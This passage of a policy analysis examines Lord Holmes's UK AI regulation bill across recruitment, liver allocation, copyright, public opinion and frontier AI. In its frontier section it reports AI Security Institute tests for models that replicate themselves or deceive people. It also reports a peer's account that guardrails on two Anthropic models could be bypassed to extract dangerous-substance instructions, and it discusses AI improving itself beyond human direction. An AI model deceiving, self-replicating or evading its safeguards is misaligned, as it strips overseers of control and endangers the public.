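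The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain characteristics protected by equality law. Other tools inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate even for monitoring bias, and suppliers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. Some suppliers also built databases from millions of people's profiles on social media and job sites.

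The auditors made 296 recommendations. The firms accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Many suppliers were already monitoring their tools for accuracy and bias. The audit is good evidence that bad practices existed, but the auditors did not count the applicants who lost an interview because of them. Firms with more to hide may also have declined to take part. Holmes also cites a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped because it penalised CVs mentioning "women's" activities. That shows how software can learn bias from past hiring, but it is only one case.

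Better evidence for Holmes's view came in March 2026, after the ICO had spoken to more than 30 employers. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), employers were in practice using them to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

Suppose an employer's software gives the graduate's CV a score of 58 and rejects everything below 60 before anyone reads it. Under Holmes's bill, her first difficulty would be finding out that software had rejected her. Clause 5 would require anyone supplying a product or service that involves AI to give "customers" clear warnings, labels and a chance to refuse consent, but the customer for a recruitment tool is the employer. Clause 2 includes a principle that businesses should be transparent about their use of AI, but only the AI Authority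 would have to have regard to it.

If she found out anyway, she would want the decision explained and reviewed. Clause 2 includes explainability, contestability and redress, again as principles for the Authority, but no clause gives her a right to any of them. The employer's AI officer would have to ensure that the firm used the tool without bias, and an accredited auditor might discover that it had not, but neither would have to reply if she wrote to them. The Authority could identify the lack of an appeal route as a gap, and ministers could then decide to add one, which might help later applicants.

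She would do better under existing law. Under the safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the employer must tell her about the automated decision, and she can contest it, put her point of view and ask for a person to look again (ICO, *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026). These rights apply where a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement (ICO, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). An automatic rejection at 58 would probably qualify. Holmes understated applicants' legal protections when he told peers in June 2026 that they had "little, if any, redress" in such cases, even if they knew about the AI.

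The Act also relaxed the previous law, which largely prohibited fully automated decisions of this kind, with narrow exceptions (Kingsley Napley, 2026). Employers may now use them more widely, except where they process special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. While the Act was still a bill, the Labour peer Lord Davies of Brixton objected that it left individuals to enforce their rights, and said companies should have to justify the automation instead. Pinsent Masons report that Holmes asked how anybody could effectively assert those rights.

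It was a good question, and the ICO's findings give more reason to ask it. An employer who wrongly believes that a human is making the decisions is unlikely to tell applicants that a machine is. A right to know whenever software has scored an application, whoever makes the final decision, would solve this problem, but Holmes's bill doesn't include one.

### The liver allocation score

The transplant patient is a young woman who has waited 25 months for a liver. Since 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has used a Transplant Benefit Score to prioritise patients for nearly 70% of the livers from donors who died of brain death. The score compares how long a patient is expected to survive over the next five years with a transplant and without one, and patients with a bigger difference are placed higher in the queue.

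In an example with invented numbers, a woman of 30 might expect to live for 4.8 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.8 without one, while a man of 60 might expect 4.3 and 2.3. His score is two years and hers is one, so he gets the liver. The transplant might give her another 40 years of life, but the score counts only the first five.

Holmes attributes her disadvantage to the use of age as a variable. The five-year limit may matter just as much, because it excludes later years of life, the main advantage of being young. The designers chose the limit because they lacked longer follow-up data and because predictions beyond five years are uncertain. That was a human judgement about what to count, and people could understand the formula and still think it unfair. Holmes also reports preliminary evidence suggesting that the scheme is meeting its aims of reducing deaths on the waiting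 list and gaining more years of life.

The score is a conventional statistical model, so it may not fall under the bill. Clause 7 defines AI partly as processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", which doesn't describe a survival formula well. Holmes also asks whether machine learning might match donors and patients more fairly. If it could, the young woman's problem would be that too little AI was used. Public engagement is the most relevant of the clauses he lists for her, because doctors can estimate survival but have no special authority on how to weigh one patient's urgent need against another's longer future.

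### Copyright and training data

The creative is a photographer who can no longer earn a living while AI developers train their models on photographs without permission or payment. At the second reading in March 2024, Holmes called for AI's inputs to be "transparent, permissioned and wherever applicable paid for", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The 25 organisations he had consulted from across the creative industries about clause 5 told him that developers were ignoring requests not to use their work, and that the work could not be removed from a model after training. In *AI Bill*, Holmes called the practice "stealing the souls of artists".

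The survey in his 2025 report comes from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers. Only 7% of the members who responded had given permission for their work to be used, and 92% wanted compensation for past use. Because writers have an interest in giving these answers, and few can tell whether a developer has used their books, the survey is better evidence of what they want than of how much of their work developers have used.

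British law allows people to mine text and data without a licence only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial AI training, which would let developers use copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Ministers argued that uncertainty about the law was holding back both AI firms and the creative industries. Holmes sided with creators, who replied that opting out would be time-consuming and might be technically impossible because no workable system existed.

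His report also states, wrongly, that the Data (Use and Access) Bill "introduced an opt-out system for copyright holders". The opt-out was a proposal in the government's consultation, as Holmes had explained one paragraph earlier. Written evidence published by UK Parliament describes it as something the government "plans to introduce". A minister told the Commons that the data bill "was never intended to be about" AI and copyright, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*.

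In January 2025 the Lords brought copyright into the bill by passing amendments from Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, to enforce existing copyright through transparency and a redress procedure. The amendments would also have required ministers to review technical ways of preventing and detecting unauthorised scraping, and to report within 18 months, as HSF Kramer's *Data (Use and Access) Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025) explains. Holmes supported the amendments and urged MPs to keep them.

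The government removed the amendments in the Commons. In May Kidron proposed a narrower version requiring AI companies to tell copyright owners what text and data they had used. The Conservative front bench, which had previously abstained, supported it, according to Complete Music Update (2025). Ministers acknowledged that transparency mattered but argued that this was the wrong bill for it and that the changes could stifle innovation. On 11 June the Lords gave way in return for a promised government report on copyright and AI (Centre Think Tank, *AI leadership requires legislation*, 2025).

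A year later Holmes was still complaining that developers took creators' work "unremunerated, unrespected and unconsented to". In the same debate, Clement-Jones said that content providers and AI developers had already signed 274 commercial licences, which disproved the "myth" that licensing was impossible. It is at least possible for a newspaper group or a picture library, but a lone photographer has much less bargaining power. Baroness Lloyd said only that she feared she would not do justice to copyright, and she did not return to it in the remaining minutes, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*. The government still had no AI bill in late 2026.

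Clause 5 of Holmes's bill would help the photographer less than Kidron's amendment would have. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the AI Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they had used, and assure it that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright law. But nothing in the clause lets the photographer see that record. Kidron's amendment would have sent the information to the owners, who could then have sued or asked for a fee.

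The clause doesn't mention payment either. Photographers could still refuse or name a price if developers had to ask them first, but clause 5(2) allows ministers to accept consent that is "express (opt-in) or implied (opt-out)". Although Holmes opposes an opt-out, this wording would let a minister use his bill to introduce one.

Holmes said in the June debate that labelling was needed "to address the IP challenge". A magazine that sees an image labelled as AI-generated might hire a photographer instead, but the label would not show photographers whether their pictures had trained the model. Because the bill defines AI so broadly, a labelling duty could also put "health warnings" on many ordinary digital services, and people would probably learn to click past them, as they do with cookie notices.

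### What the public wants

In his February 2026 briefing, Holmes blamed declining public trust partly on a lack of transparency about AI and of meaningful public engagement. He relied on the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, for evidence that people want regulation. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents that it ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

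The briefing also cites the institute's 2025 finding that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. Clement-Jones told peers in June that the 89% supported an independent AI regulator "with enforcement powers", and that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way of keeping pace with other countries.

These surveys are good evidence that regulation is popular in principle. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular law, because people can easily favour a regulator when nobody has mentioned the cost. The 48% figure suggests that opinion is less settled when the question mentions competition with other countries. Holmes's economic argument also depends on people using AI more if it is regulated, and those who say rules would make them more comfortable would not necessarily do so.

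Andrew Strait, an associate director of the institute, said at the launch of the 2025 report that most people do not rank AI as a priority on its own, but become very concerned when asked about its use in health, social care or benefits. He also said that AI's unreliability was the greatest barrier to adoption among the companies his institute dealt with. Standards might help with that, and better products would too.

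The 89% also supported a stronger body than Holmes's AI Authority, which would have no enforcement powers of its own. The Authority would not be very independent either, since clause 1 would let the Secretary of State change its functions or dissolve it, after a consultation and with Parliament's approval. The regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed in September 2026 is much closer to what the survey described.

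Holmes's remedy for distrust is clause 6, which would require the Authority to run a programme of "meaningful, long-term public engagement" and to ask the public how best to do it. At the launch, Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos called for a "deliberative platform" through which ordinary people could influence digital rights and principles. The Authority could fund such a platform under clause 6, but the clause does not guarantee the platform any influence. If a citizens' panel concluded that the five-year limit in the liver score was unfair to young patients, neither the Authority nor ministers would have to reply.

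## Frontier AI and the AI Security Institute

Holmes has said very little about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. His February 2026 briefing mentions it once, in a list of areas that ministers had said might need targeted legislation. He also gave the AI Security Institute one sentence in the briefing, calling its change of name from the AI Safety Institute "not helpful". He put the remark under public trust, next to complaints about a lack of clarity on AI safety, and did not explain it.

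### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was dealing with in other ways. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

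Under this division of labour, the institute's remit covers the problem of the scam victim in Holmes's 2025 report, because the new team works on crime, but not the job seeker's complaint about biased software. That may be why Holmes disliked the change, though he has not said so. Lord Clement-Jones criticised the renaming in January 2026, saying it muddled "two distinct concepts", and he wanted a definition of safety that included financial, societal and mental health risks (Hansard, 2026).

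Neither peer offered evidence that the name had damaged public trust, and many people have probably never heard of the institute under either name. Kyle also gave no evidence for his claim that the change matched public expectations. The word "security" suggests a narrower job than the one he described, since he wrote in his letter that the danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

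### What the institute can and cannot do

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities before and after release. In February 2026, Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that they test against "clear red lines", including whether a model can replicate itself or deceive people (Hansard, 2026). They had tested more than 30 models by then. The institute also runs a £15 million fund for research into keeping advanced AI under human control, and coordinates an international network on testing methods. Baroness Lloyd told peers in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings.

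But the developers take part voluntarily. On 16 June 2026 a peer told the Lords that the institute had found ways around the guardrails on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. When asked to give the institute a legal power to delay or prevent such launches, the minister replied that the institute had tested both models, that the government had advised companies on the risks, and that sector regulators were "best placed" to handle them, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

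That reply did not answer the question. A medicines regulator can control how a hospital uses AI in a medical device, but it can't stop a developer releasing a general-purpose model. The US government had just used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, and the institute has no comparable legal power.

Holmes criticised this arrangement in a post on his website from around March 2024. He noted that ministers were building a safety institute but "will not rush to legislate" until their understanding of the risk had matured. He reasonably asked whether the public were comfortable with AI risk "maturing" before there were laws to protect them. Sunak's ministers could fairly reply in 2024 that testing would show them what to legislate against, but that defence is weaker after two more years and tests on more than 30 models. Holmes's own worry in the post, however, was that Britain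 would lose its chance to lead and end up following other countries' rules, and he did not suggest holding back dangerous models.

The institute moved to the prime minister's office in July 2026, but the move did not make testing compulsory. Computer Weekly reported that Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned at the time that such reorganisations take 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models".

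### Amendment 59

In January 2025, Holmes moved Amendment 59 to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the closest he came to proposing a test that models must pass before they are sold. It would have required the Secretary of State to launch a review, on the day the bill became law, of standards for the data that goes into and comes out of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The review would have covered whether standards like those for medicines, food and drink could apply, and whether a minimum standard should be "a condition for market access", according to Hansard's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025). It would also have covered whether a model's inputs and outputs count as an "article" in copyright law, which could affect companies that train models abroad and offer them in Britain.

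Medicines and food are different precedents. A company generally can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it based on evidence from trials, whereas most foods go on sale without approval and inspectors check standards afterwards. A dangerous model would need something closer to the medicines approach, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. But trials test a medicine for a particular condition, and a general-purpose model has no such limit on its uses, so testers would first have to decide which abilities to look for.

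The amendment left all of this to the review. It covered only models that "operate and generate revenue" in Britain, so it might have excluded a powerful model that its developer gave away. When Holmes moved the amendment, he talked about copyright and market access but did not mention dangerous capabilities.

Lord Vallance replied that the government's consultation on copyright and AI was "in a sense, the very review that this amendment seeks", and that a second review would prejudge it. He also reminded peers that the institute looked at some of the safety issues. His answer was fair on copyright but poor on market access, because a copyright consultation would not decide whether a model was safe enough to sell, and the institute could not keep an unsafe one off the market. Holmes called the answer "full, clear and helpful" and withdrew the amendment.

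### A dangerous model under the AI bill

The AI bill would apply to frontier models, since its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI. Suppose a developer with a London office has finished a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. The AI Authority would have to monitor risks across the economy, so it could warn ministers about the model. The developer would need an AI officer to ensure that it used the model safely, and would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems.

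The bill does not require the developer to wait for the auditors before releasing the model, or set out what should happen if they found something alarming. One of the principles in clause 2 is that businesses should test their AI thoroughly, but only the Authority has to have regard to it. The bill requires no licence and no testing before release, and it sets no capability level at which stricter rules begin.

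Clause 5 lets ministers make different audit rules for different cases, so they might require, by regulation, an early and thorough audit of the most powerful models. Clause 8 would let them punish a developer who refused. A ban on releasing a model that failed its audit would be harder to justify, because requiring developers to admit auditors is very different from requiring them to obey auditors. Ministers who wanted that power would be safer asking Parliament for it.

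The lack of a threshold fits poorly with Holmes's own principle that rules should be proportionate to risk. By that principle, the developer of this model should face much heavier duties than a five-person design studio that has bought a hiring tool, but clause 4 would simply require both to appoint an AI officer.

The bill does not mention the institute either. The government was setting up the institute when Holmes first introduced the bill in November 2023. The Authority would need the institute's expertise to judge a frontier model, but the bill does not require the two to share information.

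### Frontier models in the June 2026 debate

In his opening speech on 4 June 2026, Holmes talked about harms people were already suffering and opportunities Britain was missing. He mentioned job seekers, benefit claimants, teachers and teenagers, but not frontier models or the institute. This fits his argument in his February briefing that AI legislation was "not a future concern" because the technology was already affecting people.

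Several of his colleagues spoke about frontier AI instead. Tarassenko wanted to make the institute an independent statutory body. He pointed out that the institute was the only government organisation outside America to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, but that a future British government could repurpose or close it overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill to prevent this, but it was not drawn in the ballot for debating time. He also wanted the institute to be ready by 2028 to advise on whether AI designed by AI was safe to use or should be banned, because Anthropic thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to improve itself by then. Ministers could then act on the advice, if necessary by using regulations to amend existing Acts.

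An Act would make the institute harder to abolish, but would not by itself oblige a company to hand over a model. For that reason, Tarassenko had suggested in January that the government also consult on legal compulsion (Hansard, 2026).

Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, wanted binding rules at the point of development. He said that Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but that a company more interested in profit might not be so careful. Lord Young of Acton, by contrast, thought that Anthropic's decision to refer Mythos to the institute showed that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Watson's argument is stronger, because one company's caution is poor evidence of how its competitors will behave. The launch that peers complained about 12 days later also suggests that a company can submit a model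 for testing and still release it with known weaknesses.

Lord Harper called the institute one of the things Britain was doing well and did not ask for new powers over developers. Baroness Lloyd agreed with his praise and promised the institute the money it needed, according to Parallel Parliament. Their case is that voluntary cooperation works. The institute gets unusually early access to models, and developers might share less with a body that could block their products. But that case depends on every important developer continuing to cooperate.

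Holmes's demand for a cross-sector law does not settle this dispute, because a law can cover every sector and still apply only when somebody uses a model. His bill does apply to firms that develop AI, but the duties it places on them are too light to achieve what Watson wants.

Ministers had given Holmes an opening to argue for more. When he asked about cross-sector legislation in April 2025, Vallance told him that existing regulators would handle most AI but that the newest models, and superintelligence "as it arrives", would need general, cross-cutting work. Vallance was admitting that the sector-by-sector approach had limits. Holmes could not respond then, because a peer who asks an oral question normally gets only one follow-up. He asked about AI policy again in June and July, and used his follow-ups to press Vallance on cross-sector rules, consistency and recruitment.

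### Superintelligence

The Lords discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Holmes did not speak on any of these occasions, although the last was on the date of his briefing. There is no known statement by him on superintelligence, loss of human control or human extinction. His silence is not evidence of whether he takes these dangers seriously.

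The main disagreement in those debates was over whether a ban could work. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath proposed an international moratorium and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries can reach such agreements in difficult times. Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham argued that a rogue state could hide an AI project much more easily than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided moratorium would only constrain the West. Lord Goldsmith had suggested a partial answer three weeks earlier. He proposed monitoring the supply of advanced chips, because they come from a small number of machines and developers install them in enormous data centres. This answer holds only while the most dangerous models need that much computing power.

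Baroness Harding asked for a Warnock-style commission on the ethics of superintelligence, according to Hansard (2026). The Warnock committee recommended a 14-day limit on research using human embryos before anyone needed it, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about two days.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States have proposed similar bans. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Goldsmith and 15 former ministers.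 The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

It is unclear whether Holmes signed the letter. Stan names only some of the signatories, and Holmes is not among them or among the supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, an earlier and milder appeal from the campaign group that published the letter. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Its supporters include Clement-Jones, Watson and Viscount Camrose, the former Conservative AI minister who opposed Holmes's bill in 2024. Camrose's support shows that a politician can think a general AI law is premature and still want rules for frontier models.

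On 30 November, Burnham himself told a Commons committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

### The October 2026 clause

In October 2026 the government proposed going further than Holmes's bill in one respect. It added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. For the model that can attack power stations, these powers would be much more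 useful than an AI officer. But if the powers depend on a British company using the model, they might not apply to a model that only attackers used.

Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably leaves Parliament one day to examine it. She also fears that regulation will make Britain lose access to foreign models, and cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Her first objection is stronger. Britain had no general AI law when those delays occurred, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of what this clause would do.

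It is not known whether Holmes spoke on the clause or what he thinks of it. The clause would give ministers the kind of binding power over developers that his own bill lacks. But ministers introduced it without the long public engagement that he considers essential to any AI law.
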